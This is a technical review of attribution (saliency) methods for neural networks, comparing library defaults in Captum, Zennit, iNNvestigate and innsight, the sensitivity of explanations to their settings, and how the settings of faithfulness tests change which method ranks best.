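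iNNvestigate gives many methods a common interface so that researchers can compare them. As Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018), in *iNNvestigate neural networks!*, describe it, it takes a Keras network and runs the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop, Deep Taylor decomposition or LRP. It also includes a version of the pixel-flipping test. Development seems to have stopped. ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of innvestigate* dates the latest release, 2.1.2, to more than two years ago, and an automated check from August 2025, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, gave the project 0 for maintenance. Users also have to switch off eager execution, the normal mode of TensorFlow 2.

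Captum is the general-purpose library for PyTorch, and its developers still maintain it. Its *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* gives 0.9.0 as the current release. Its *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* covers gradient methods, Guided Backprop, occlusion and Shapley values, plus NoiseTunnel, a wrapper that applies SmoothGrad's averaging to any other method. Captum also has LIME and Kernel SHAP. Anders and colleagues warn that running LRP in Captum at the settings LRP researchers now recommend takes a lot of work.

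Anders and colleagues wrote Zennit, another PyTorch library, largely to fill that gap. It has ready-made LRP composites and canonizers, along with SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and occlusion. A user can also combine a composite with SmoothGrad to average LRP maps over noisy copies of the input. Zennit is at version 1.0.0 and under active development.

innsight does a similar job for the programming language R. Koenen (2025), in *Get the Insights of Your Neural Network*, documents version 0.3.2, which includes the gradient methods and LRP and calls other R packages for LIME and Shapley values. Version 0.4.0 has since added functions that work directly on any differentiable torch model, as the change log of innsight shows.

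*Quantus* evaluates attribution maps made by other software. It offers more than 30 metrics in six categories, including faithfulness, localization and randomization. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), who introduced it, counted two metrics in Captum. They left out iNNvestigate as having none, although it contains the pixel-flipping test. According to iNNvestigate's version log, that test had a bug with colour images until version 2.0.2, so older results from it may need checking. The metrics in Quantus also have settings, and the software warns users to think about them.

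### The defaults side by side

The table also includes Xplique, a TensorFlow library from deel-ai, and the original LIME and shap packages. The iNNvestigate values probably describe version 1, because the online reference still lists PatternNet, whose leftover code the developers removed in version 2.0.1.

| Method | Library | Version documented | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | iNNvestigate | probably 1.x | 64 copies, noise level not stated |
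| SmoothGrad | Captum | online code, release 0.9.0 current | 5 copies, σ = 1.0 |
| SmoothGrad | Zennit | 0.4.4 | 20 copies, σ = 10% of the input range |
| SmoothGrad | Koenen (innsight) | 0.3.2 | 50 copies, σ = 10% of the input range |
| SmoothGrad | deel-ai (Xplique) | not stated | 50 copies, σ = 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | iNNvestigate | probably 1.x | 64 steps |
| Integrated gradients | Zennit | 0.4.4 | 20 steps, all-zero reference point |
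| LRP, ε-rule | iNNvestigate | probably 1.x | ε = 0.0000001 alone, 0.1 in presets A and B |
| LRP, ε-rule | Koenen (innsight) | 0.3.2 | ε = 0.01 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | Zennit | 0.5.0 | α = 2, β = 1 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | Koenen (innsight) | 0.3.2 | α = 0.5 |
| LIME, images | Captum | online code, release 0.9.0 current | 25 copies, kernel width 1.0, lasso |
| LIME, images | LIME package | not stated | 1,000 copies, kernel width 0.25, ridge |
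| Kernel SHAP | Captum's *KernelShap* | online reference, release 0.9.0 current | 25 subsets |
| Kernel SHAP | shap package | not stated | 2d + 2,048 subsets for d features |

Even a single library can give two defaults for the same setting. In Captum, the function signatures for LIME and Kernel SHAP set 25 samples, but the descriptions below them give the default as 50. The code uses the value in the signature, so a researcher who relied on the description could mistakenly report 50 samples after using 25.

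For the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), integrated gradients should give 1, but the formula gives 0.90 with 20 steps and 0.97 with 64.

For the earlier neuron with contributions 4, 2 and −5.9 and a relevance of 0.1, the libraries' values of ε give these results:

| ε | z = 4 | z = 2 | z = −5.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000001 | 4.00 | 2.00 | −5.90 |
| 0.01 | 3.64 | 1.82 | −5.36 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −2.95 |

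iNNvestigate's stand-alone LRP-ε is therefore practically the basic rule. Its presets, which are composites for convolutional networks, use an ε a million times larger.

innsight's α = 0.5 differs from every recommendation for the αβ-rule, which are all for α = 1 or 2. If the rule conserves relevance, the other half has to go to the negative contributions, with a positive sign. A neuron with contributions 4, 2 and −1 and a relevance of 5 then passes on 1.67, 0.83 and 2.5, so the input that counted against the neuron gets the most credit. A user who selects the αβ-rule in innsight should set α explicitly. innsight's overall LRP default is the basic rule, which doesn't have this problem.

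### Defaults that change the question

Some defaults determine which class the map explains. iNNvestigate explains the highest-scoring output. In Captum, users need to specify a class unless the model has only one output. Koenen's innsight explains the first ten outputs regardless of the input image, which for a standard ImageNet classifier are seven fish classes and three bird classes.

If the user doesn't specify a target, Zennit adds up the gradients of all classes, each weighted by that class's score. Suppose the logits are 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and a pixel's derivative is 1 for "cat" and −2 for "dog". iNNvestigate's gradient for the top class, "cat", is 1. Zennit's default gives 5·1 + 3·(−2) = −1, so the pixel appears to count against the prediction. Zennit's example avoids this by passing a vector that selects one class.

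By default, Zennit's occlusion hides everything outside an 8 by 8 window, whereas ordinary occlusion hides the patch inside it. If a classifier needs two patches together to recognise a bicycle, hiding either one removes the classifier's whole score, so ordinary occlusion marks both as important. Zennit's version gives both low importance because neither patch is enough alone. If either patch is enough, ordinary occlusion gives both low importance and Zennit's version marks both as important.

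### What a noise level of 1.0 means

Captum adds noise with a default standard deviation of 1.0, in whatever units the input has. Networks trained on ImageNet usually expect pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, then normalized by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation (0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue). For these networks, the default is about 23% of the red channel's range, or 21% of the full range of the three channels together. If the network takes pixels between 0 and 1 directly, the same default is 100% of the range.

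| Default | Pixels from 0 to 1 | ImageNet normalization | Pixels from 0 to 255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captum, σ = 1.0 | 100% | about 23% | 0.4% |
| Xplique, σ = 0.2 | 20% | about 4.5% | 0.08% |
| Zennit and innsight, 10% of range | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Smilkov and colleagues advise a noise level of 10% to 20% of the input range. Captum's default is slightly above this for normalized inputs and far outside it for the other two scales, at 100% and 0.4%. At 100%, between 62% and 66% of the noisy values fall below black or above white, depending on the pixel's original brightness. At 0.4%, the result is close to the plain gradient. Xplique's default matches the advice only for pixels from 0 to 1. Zennit and innsight multiply the noise level by the range of the input, so their defaults adjust to its scale. The last row assumes an image that uses the full range.

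Captum's default of five copies also leaves about 3.6 times as much random error as iNNvestigate's 64. The two libraries' default SmoothGrad maps therefore differ greatly in precision, and they may also estimate different quantities.

### Why 25 samples can't score 50 superpixels

LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a linear model. For each altered image, the intercept plus the coefficients of the visible superpixels should equal the classifier's output, which gives one equation. With 50 superpixels, there are 51 unknowns. Twenty-five equations leave at least 26 of them free, so infinitely many sets of scores fit the data equally well.

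The same thing happens with three superpixels and two altered images. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.6 when superpixels 1 and 2 are visible and 0.6 when 2 and 3 are visible, and the intercept is 0. All of these scores fit exactly:

| Solution | Superpixel 1 | Superpixel 2 | Superpixel 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
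| Another exact fit | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The data can't show whether superpixel 2 matters most or not at all, so the answer depends on the regularization. A weak ridge penalty leads to the first row and a weak lasso penalty to the second, so the penalty affects the scores as much as the classifier does.

Captum fits LIME with a lasso, which generally keeps no more features than it has samples. With the default 25 samples, at least 25 of the 50 superpixels therefore get a score of exactly zero. Changing the random seed changes the altered images and may well change which superpixels score zero.

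More samples don't remove the effect of the penalty, and Captum's default of 0.01 can erase a map of the probability while barely affecting a map of the logit. Each superpixel is visible with probability 0.5, so its visibility has a variance of 0.25. With many samples of roughly equal weight, the lasso therefore moves each coefficient towards zero by 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 and stops at zero. If a probability of 1 were spread evenly over 50 superpixels, each coefficient would be 0.02 without the penalty, so the penalty would leave the map blank. If the target were a logit of 20, the penalty would reduce each coefficient from 0.4 to 0.36.

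Captum's LIME is also hardly local. By default, it replaces hidden superpixels with zeros and measures the cosine distance between the altered image and the original. That distance can't exceed 1, so with a kernel width of 1.0 no altered image gets a weight below exp(−½) ≈ 0.61. In the LIME package, an image with 10% of its superpixels left visible gets a weight of 0.02.

For Kernel SHAP, the defaults in Captum and the shap package differ even more. With 50 features, the shap package evaluates 2,148 subsets and Captum evaluates 25. Captum also treats every number in the input as a separate feature unless the user supplies a mask that groups them. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it therefore has 25 equations for 150,528 unknowns. The documentation advises users to group the features, and the code warns them when there are more than 10,000.

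Captum's default of 25 samples for Kernel SHAP can be enough for very small problems. The method's reference page uses it for an example with four groups of pixels, which have only 16 possible subsets. The page's example with 16 separate pixels uses 200 samples. The same ratio of samples to features would give 625 samples for 50 superpixels.

### Four meanings of "we used the default"

When a paper reports default settings, it may mean the values in the original paper, the values in the authors' own code, the defaults of some other library, or the settings that later research recommends. For LIME on images, these are all different:

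| Meaning | Settings for LIME |
| --- | --- |
| Original paper | Euclidean distance and a kernel formula without the factor of 2 |
| Authors' code | 1,000 copies, cosine distance, kernel width 0.25, ridge regression |
| Another library (Captum) | 25 copies, cosine distance, kernel width 1.0, lasso |
| Later recommendation | As many samples as S-LIME's stability test requires, or the widest kernel that reaches OptiLIME's target for fit |

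For LRP, switching from a library default to a later recommendation can reverse a ranking. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' ImageNet test, the basic rule scored lower than Guided Backprop and the composites scored higher. Two researchers could both truthfully report that they ran LRP in iNNvestigate with default settings, yet rank it differently. The one who used the stand-alone LRP-ε would probably rank LRP below Guided Backprop, and the one who used a preset would probably rank it above.

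Some libraries have adopted later recommendations as their defaults. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes EpsilonGammaBox, which largely follows the recommended composite for convolutional networks, with the zᴮ-rule in the first layer and γ = 0.25.

Users may also copy settings from a library's examples. Anders and colleagues demonstrate EpsilonGammaBox on random numbers, with −3 and 3 as the lower and upper input limits. In a normalized photograph, black in the red channel is −2.12. With the correct lower limit, a black pixel with a weight of 1 contributes −2.12 + 2.12 = 0 under the zᴮ-rule. With −3, it contributes −2.12 + 3 = 0.88, so it receives some of the relevance even though it did not help activate the neuron.

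The version matters even when a default stays the same. In an older release, Captum's *NoiseTunnel* took the number of noisy copies as `n_samples`. The current code calls it `nt_samples` and passes any other argument to the wrapped method. Kernel SHAP also has an `n_samples` argument, so an old script that wraps it and sets `n_samples=50` to get 50 noisy copies would now run with the default 5 copies and 50 subsets for each, without an error message.

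### The case for and against defaults

The main argument for using defaults is that they stop researchers from tuning a method to the test. Someone who tries 30 settings of a favoured method and one of each rival will tend to find that the favourite wins. Defaults only partly prevent this, because the researcher can still choose the library. The table lists five defaults for SmoothGrad, so a researcher could try all five and report one as "the default".

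Another argument for testing defaults is that people use them. If engineers call Captum's LIME without changing anything, a test with the default 25 samples, rather than 10,000, measures the quality of the explanations they get. This is a good reason, but it limits the conclusion to one version of one library. It also assumes that users leave the settings alone, and Captum's own examples often change them. One example applies the SmoothGrad wrapper with σ = 0.02 and four copies.

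Some defaults, however, look like placeholders. Captum's documentation gives no reason for 5 noisy copies or 25 samples. Low numbers make a first run quick, which helps when checking that the code works, but the results are weak evidence of how good the method is.

Developers also don't give every method equal care. Several of Zennit's authors helped develop LRP, and the library includes LRP composites based on years of research. By default, it runs SmoothGrad with 20 copies and integrated gradients with 20 steps. A comparison using Zennit's defaults would favour LRP, even if nobody intended it. With innsight's defaults, LRP would use the basic rule throughout, and SmoothGrad would use the 50 copies that Smilkov and colleagues found sufficient.

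The case for using defaults is weakest for the number of samples, because raising it until the scores settle gives a researcher little room to favour one method and mainly takes more computing time. The case is stronger for noise levels, kernel widths and LRP rules, where a default at least fixes the choice before anyone sees the results, provided that the paper names the library, its version and the scale of the inputs.

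## How much does an explanation change when one setting changes?

Since libraries run the same method with very different defaults, users need to know how much each setting matters. Bansal and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in their 2020 study, SAM, by changing one setting at a time and comparing the resulting maps.

### The SAM experiments

The study used 1,735 ImageNet photographs, drawn at random from those that all four classifiers labelled correctly. Two classifiers were the ordinary networks GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same architectures but were trained adversarially, meaning that they learned from images with small pixel changes designed to mislead them. Researchers call such networks robust.

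The study covered SmoothGrad, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, brings the class probability close to zero. It starts from a rough mask and improves the mask over 300 steps by default.

For each method, Bansal and colleagues made a reference map, mostly at the original default settings, and then varied one setting. With SmoothGrad, for example, they compared the map from 50 noisy copies of the image with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800. They measured how similar the maps were by rank correlation, SSIM and a comparison of local edge directions. Because two maps can look different and still be equally accurate, Bansal and colleagues also computed each map's localization error, insertion score and deletion score.

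The table gives results for ResNet-50 and its robust version. An SSIM of 1 means two maps are identical. The spread is the standard deviation of one image's localization error across the values tried, averaged over all images. The average error was between 0.26 and 0.46.

| Setting varied | SSIM, ordinary | SSIM, robust | Spread, ordinary | Spread, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 copies | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
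| Occlusion, patch of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Occlusion, patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| LIME, five random seeds | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, five random seeds | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Making the occlusion patch one pixel wider or narrower left the maps nearly identical, yet it moved the localization error about as much as changing the number of SmoothGrad copies did. Bansal and colleagues put this effect at about 10% of the mean error, but the figures in their supplement come to between 12% and 26%, depending on the classifier. Localization tests often threshold the map to get an outline, then check whether the outline overlaps the object enough. If each image counts as a hit or a miss, one changed result among three patch sizes gives a standard deviation of 0.47 for that image, so an average standard deviation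 of 0.12 across images means that the result changed for about one image in four. Insertion and deletion scores varied less in proportion to their means.

A method's apparent sensitivity also depends on the range of settings tested. For occlusion on ResNet-50, the spread of the insertion score was 0.023 for patches of 52 to 54 pixels and 0.149 for patches of 5 to 53 pixels. Changes in patch size and blur radius have no common scale, so a claim that one setting matters more than another holds only for the ranges tested.

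Varying one setting at a time also misses interactions. The number of SmoothGrad copies has no effect when the noise level is zero, because all the copies are identical, and it matters more as the noise grows. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports such interactions for methods that score training examples instead of input features. Changing one setting could alter how sensitive the results were to another, and the best settings differed between datasets and models.

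### Ordinary and robust classifiers

Accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less for the robust classifiers than for the ordinary ones. This is an average over five sweeps, three scores and two architectures, and the advantage depends heavily on the method:

| Setting varied | Ordinary spread divided by robust spread |
| --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 copies | 3.8 |
| Occlusion, patch of 52 to 54 pixels | 2.9 |
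| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 2.7 |
| Occlusion, patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 1.5 |
| LIME, random seed | 1.2 |

SmoothGrad has less random error in a robust network because the derivative varies little between noisy copies of the image. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to an image, the rank correlation between the gradients before and after was about 36 times as high for robust classifiers as for ordinary ones. LIME and large occlusion patches remove whole regions of the image, and adversarial training on single pixels doesn't prepare a network for that. With these two methods, the robust classifiers didn't consistently give more similar maps than the ordinary ones.

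The stability of an explanation therefore depends on both the model and the attribution method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues this for medical image classifiers, whose attribution maps can shift during fine-tuning while accuracy stays the same. On this view, anyone who claims stability has to name the attribution method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that robust models tend to give more consistent explanations, which agrees with the SAM results for gradient methods.

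Robust training is a limited remedy, though. The robust networks classified 51% and 56% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 69% and 76% for the ordinary ones. Also, someone who has to explain a classifier already in use can't replace it with one that is easier to explain.

### Individual explanations and dataset averages

Researchers usually report a method's mean score over a dataset. This mean can stay the same even if every single explanation changes. Suppose LIME explains four images with two different seeds and gets these insertion scores:

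| Image | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Random effects like these largely cancel in the mean. If they are independent across n images, the standard deviation of the mean is √n times smaller than that of one image's score, and √n is about 42 for 1,735 images. In the SAM study, changing LIME's seed gave one image's insertion score a standard deviation of 0.042 to 0.046, so the dataset mean should have a standard deviation of only about 0.001.

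The number of superpixels moved LIME's insertion score 130.5 times as much as the seed did, but Bansal and colleagues calculated both effects from dataset means, where the seed's effect had almost disappeared. The ratio for a single image is only about 130.5/42, or 3, if the number of superpixels shifts the scores of all images alike, and higher if images shift in different directions. The same caution applies to Meaningful Perturbation, where the number of steps moved the mean insertion score 74 times as much as the seed did, and the blur radius 16.6 times as much.

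A researcher who ranks methods by their mean result on a large dataset can mostly ignore the random seed. But a doctor looking at the heatmap of one scan, or a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused, needs to know how much that explanation would change in another run.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations of individual credit decisions change when only the background data changes. They kept the trained model and the input fixed and ran Kernel SHAP five times, each time with a new random draw of 100 background rows. For an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, on a credit dataset with ten features, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, and the software could evaluate all of them, so the differences should come from the background rows.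 A better way of choosing the rows lowered the figure to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the top-ranked feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs.

These changes barely affected the usual distance between two lists of attributions. Hwang and colleagues set a threshold for substantial disagreement by simulating random attributions, and the share of pairs beyond it rounded to 0%. The top feature can change even when the distance is small. If two features get 0.050 and 0.048 in one run and 0.048 and 0.051 in the next, the distance is under 0.004, but the second feature now ranks first. Similarly, in the SAM results, a one-pixel change in patch size left the overall similarity high but changed the result of the test.

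### How the regions change a LIME explanation

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, studied LIME on scanned documents such as invoices and budgets, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. They changed only how they divided the page into regions, comparing two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift (the LIME package's default) and SLIC, with a plain grid and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Agreement in the table is the rank correlation between repeated runs with different random samples.

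| Regions | Agreement | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

This supports the SAM finding that the superpixels strongly affect LIME's accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues also cite Pihlgren and Främling, who concluded in 2025 that segmentation and smoothing affect the quality of image explanations more than the choice of perturbation method does. The number of regions accounts for part of the effect, because more regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same samples. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer grids, agreement fell from 0.84 with a 4 by 4 grid to 0.62 with a 30 by 10 grid.

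The insertion and deletion scores are harder to interpret. The tests restored or removed one region at a time, so the size of each step changed along with the explanation.

The choice of regions also affected whether LIME exposed a known fault. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal the class, and classifiers learn to rely on them. In a check of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15 documents, and in the other 10 its average rank was about 39. The code covers a small area, so a superpixel tends to merge it with the background.

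### Is insensitivity a sign of quality?

Bansal and colleagues propose scoring attribution methods on their sensitivity to hyper-parameters, for the sake of reproducibility and trust. Two people who explain the same prediction with the same method should get the same map, even if they pick different seeds, and doctors and judges have little reason to rely on a map that depends on an arbitrary choice. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly calls for attribution methods that depend less on hyper-parameters and have guaranteed limits on their error.

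Low sensitivity to settings is not enough to make a method good, because a method that ignored the model and returned the same map every time would be perfectly insensitive but useless. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which proposes a reliability metric, notes that a constant map satisfies many stability requirements. Its impossibility proofs exclude such maps by also requiring the explanation to respond to the model.

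Some real methods come fairly close to this. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Attention Rollout, which combines the network's attention weights across layers, was the most stable when the image changed slightly, with a sensitivity score of 0.09, against 0.19 for RISE in second place. Yet the highest point of its map fell inside the box around the object in only 64% of images, and a random point would land there in about 61%. It also gives the same map whichever class the user asks about, because its formula doesn't include the class. The study varied the image, not the settings, but this kind of map could also do well in a ranking by sensitivity to settings.

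SHAP users can summarise the background data by a few cluster centres, found with the K-Means algorithm, instead of drawing random rows. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs much more alike, so K-Means would rank higher on stability. They also compared both options with explanations that used the whole training set as background. For a decision tree on the credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially in 89% of comparisons for K-Means and 6% for random rows. The K-Means explanations aren't necessarily wrong, since a different background defines different Shapley values, but they would mislead a user who wanted a comparison with the whole training set.

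Smoothing can make maps more stable and harder to tell apart. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of SmoothGrad copies, the map of the ordinary ResNet-50 came to resemble the gradient of the robust one, and the SSIM rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. They warn that a user could wrongly conclude that the two networks behave alike. Some of this increase is harmless, because random noise lowers the similarity of any two maps and averaging removes it. But Guided Backprop, which doesn't average over noisy copies, also raised the average similarity, from 0.239 to 0.377.

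Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Yeh and colleagues that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, no less faithful. Sarpong and Commey add that faithfulness at one input and average faithfulness over nearby inputs are different goals, and the user has to decide which one matters.

### Settings that control error and settings that define the question

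The earlier contrast between the number of samples and the reference point extends to other settings. Some settings control numerical error, meaning how precisely the software computes a given quantity, while others determine which quantity it computes. Only the second kind would still affect the map if the method had unlimited computing time.

| Setting | What it controls |
| --- | --- |
| Random seed, number of samples or noisy copies | Numerical error |
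| Number of steps in integrated gradients | Numerical error |
| Patch size, superpixels, number of layers with LRP's flat rule | The question: how large are the parts being scored? |
| Noise level, kernel width | The question: how far from the input should the explanation hold? |
| Replacement value, choice of background data | The question: compared with what? |

Using too few integration steps can cause large numerical errors. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses integrated gradients to score internal parts of a language model, then compares how similar the scores are in different conditions. The difference in similarity was 0.06 with one step and 0.10 with two or three. It jumped to 0.31 with four steps, then fell gradually to 0.26 with seven, the number of steps used in the main analysis. A researcher who stopped at three steps would have reported less than half the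 effect found with seven. This sensitivity is purely a defect, because nobody would choose three steps out of interest in the three-step answer.

Patch size is different because it changes what occlusion tests. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on an empty background and ran occlusion with several patch sizes. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because enough of the ball stayed visible for the classifier to recognise it. These maps correctly show that the classifier doesn't need any one small part of the ball, though the paper treats them as errors caused by a poor choice of patch. Occlusion with a larger patch tests whether the classifier needs the ball as a whole.

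Large patches make it harder to see where an object ends. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch. A 53-pixel patch hides the whole ball whenever their centres are within 17 pixels of each other, both horizontally and vertically. The map therefore shows a square about 35 pixels wide, nearly twice the width of the ball. LRP's flat rule involves a similar trade-off between detail and scale, so a low similarity between a detailed map and a coarse one does not mean LRP is faulty.

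For tabular data, the size of the neighbourhood can determine whether an explanation gives a feature any importance. In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) use an example in which the output is 1 if two features, v₁ and v₂, are both above −1/3, and 0 otherwise. Each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. At an input with v₂ = −0.9, changing v₁ has no effect on the output, so an explanation based on a small neighbourhood gives v₁ a score of zero. Over the full range of the data, v₂ is above −1/3 two thirds of the time, so raising v₁ past −1/3 increases the output by 2/3 on average. Bladen and colleagues found that LIME's default settings tend to show the broad effect, and that users often have to tune LIME to see the local one.

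The distinction also helps explain why some settings change dataset averages much more than others. Sampling errors go in different directions for different images and mostly cancel, whereas a larger patch or fewer superpixels can shift the results for most images the same way. Numerical error doesn't always cancel, though, because too few integration steps can bias every explanation in the same direction.

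Some settings don't fit neatly into either group. In SHAP, the choice of background data defines the question, but the number of rows randomly sampled from it controls numerical error. The number of steps in Meaningful Perturbation ought to control only numerical error, but on an ordinary network the search may never settle. In one SAM example with ResNet-50, the mask was stable at step 209, noisy at 289, stable again at 379 and noisy at 449. With the robust network, it settled after about 10 steps. Extra computing time doesn't help on the ordinary network, so the sensitivity there is a weakness of the method.

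Bansal and colleagues' proposal therefore works well for settings that control numerical error. Other things being equal, a method that needs 100,000 samples to give a repeatable answer is worse than one that needs 1,000, even if remedies such as S-LIME can find the right number automatically. But when a setting defines which question the method answers, a large change in the map can be correct.

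Users often have no reason to prefer one setting to another. Bansal and colleagues point out that someone running occlusion usually doesn't know how large the important object is, so the choice between a 29-pixel and a 53-pixel patch is arbitrary in practice. In that case, showing maps for several patch sizes is more honest than picking one.

A very small change in a setting, such as from a 52-pixel patch to a 53-pixel one, should change a method's results only slightly, because both settings test essentially the same thing. In the SAM study, occlusion maps mostly did stay similar, with SSIM values between 0.92 and 0.99. The localization error still varied by 12% to 26% of its mean, so much of that instability probably comes from the localization test.

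## How do the settings of the test decide which method wins?

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, count at least three settings in a faithfulness metric and often more, compared with one or none in most localization metrics. The main ones are:

| Setting | Common choices |
| --- | --- |
| Replacement value | Black, white, mean colour, blur, noise, a reconstruction from nearby pixels |
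| Unit and step size | Single pixels, square patches or superpixels, one or many at a time |
| Removal order | Most relevant first or least relevant first |
| Read-out | Logit, probability or accuracy, for the predicted or the true class |
| Part of the curve | All of it, or only the first part |
| Preparation of the map | Signed, absolute or positive values, with or without rescaling |
| Localization threshold | A fraction of the highest attribution, or a share of the pixels |

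A single experiment can specify most of these settings. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes pixels from the least to the most relevant and replaces them with the mean of each colour channel. It records the softmax probability of the target class at 128 levels of removal, up to 90% of the image, and excludes images that the network misclassified. The paper calls this test pixel deletion, and a higher area under the curve is better because the least relevant pixels go first. Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test removes the most relevant pixels first, so a lower area is better. Readers who assume from the names that the two tests are scored the same way will misinterpret one set of results.

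### The linear example again

The model f(x) = x₁ + 3·x₂ outputs 13 at the input (10, 1). Gradient times input ranks x₁ first, and the gradient ranks x₂ first. Which of them does better on the deletion test depends on what "removing" a feature means:

| What removal does | Score when x₁ goes first | Score when x₂ goes first | Better method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets the feature to 0 | 13 → 3 → 0 | 13 → 10 → 0 | Gradient times input |
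| Lowers the feature by 1 | 13 → 12 → 9 | 13 → 10 → 9 | Gradient |

Insertion gives the same two winners. Starting from (0, 0), restoring x₁ gives 10 and restoring x₂ gives 3. Starting from (9, 0), restoring x₁ gives 10 and restoring x₂ gives 12.

In a linear model with weights wᵢ, replacing xᵢ with x′ᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the best deletion order runs from the largest of these amounts to the smallest. Integrated gradients with reference point x′ gives each input exactly this amount, so it gets the best possible deletion score whenever its reference point equals the test's replacement value. Deep networks aren't linear, but a method that treats black as "absent" may still have an advantage in a test that paints pixels black.

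Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, conclude from a similar linear case that pixel flipping is the wrong test for some methods. They consider it unfair to the gradient, because pixel flipping measures contribution and the gradient measures sensitivity. Their objection is fair for tests that set pixels to a fixed value, but a removal test can also measure sensitivity if it changes every feature by the same amount, as the second row of the table shows.

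### Two propositions and a sign error

Picard and colleagues work out which methods are optimal for linear models in general. For these models, the signed gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights wᵢ. Gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all rank the features by wᵢxᵢ, provided that they use zero as the replacement value or reference point. The paper's two propositions are that ranking by wᵢxᵢ gives the lowest possible deletion score if removal sets features to zero, and that ranking by wᵢ gives the lowest possible score if removal adds random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

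The second proposition has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 averages +½, so "removing" a feature with a positive weight raises the score. In the example, the average score rises from 13 to 14.5 if x₂ is removed first and to 13.5 if x₁ is removed first. It reaches 15 once both are removed, in either order. A lower score is better, so the gradient loses because it removes x₂ first. The sum in the paper's appendix is smallest when the smallest weights come first, which is the reverse of what the proof concludes.

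The proposition holds for noise that lowers features on average, such as noise between −1 and 0. Noise that averages zero leaves a linear model's expected score unchanged, so every order does equally well. The paper's general claim is still true despite the error, because the gradient is already optimal when each feature is lowered by 1. But the proposition doesn't describe the uniform noise in the paper's experiments, which replaces the pixel instead of adding to it. With that noise, the best order for a linear model is by wᵢ(xᵢ − ½).

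### Eleven replacement values on a deep network

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran every method at Xplique's default settings and tried eleven options for the replacement value, including zero, the mean colour of the dataset or of the image, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled image frequencies. The deletion ranking differed greatly between options.

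Picard and colleagues computed the insertion ranking from 14,000 explanations and found it much more stable. To find out why, they measured how unfamiliar the altered images were to the network, using the distance between its internal representation of each image and that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. Insertion starts with the whole image replaced, so a method scores well if it needs only a few steps to produce an image that is more familiar to the network. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly measures how the network handles unnatural images, and that its stability is no reason to trust it. The insertion ranking was also somewhat less stable on a vision transformer.

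*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports ResNet-18 scores that fit this pattern. The two learned masks are the paper's own method.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion, blurred start | Insertion, grey start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Random map | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Learned mask, smooth | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
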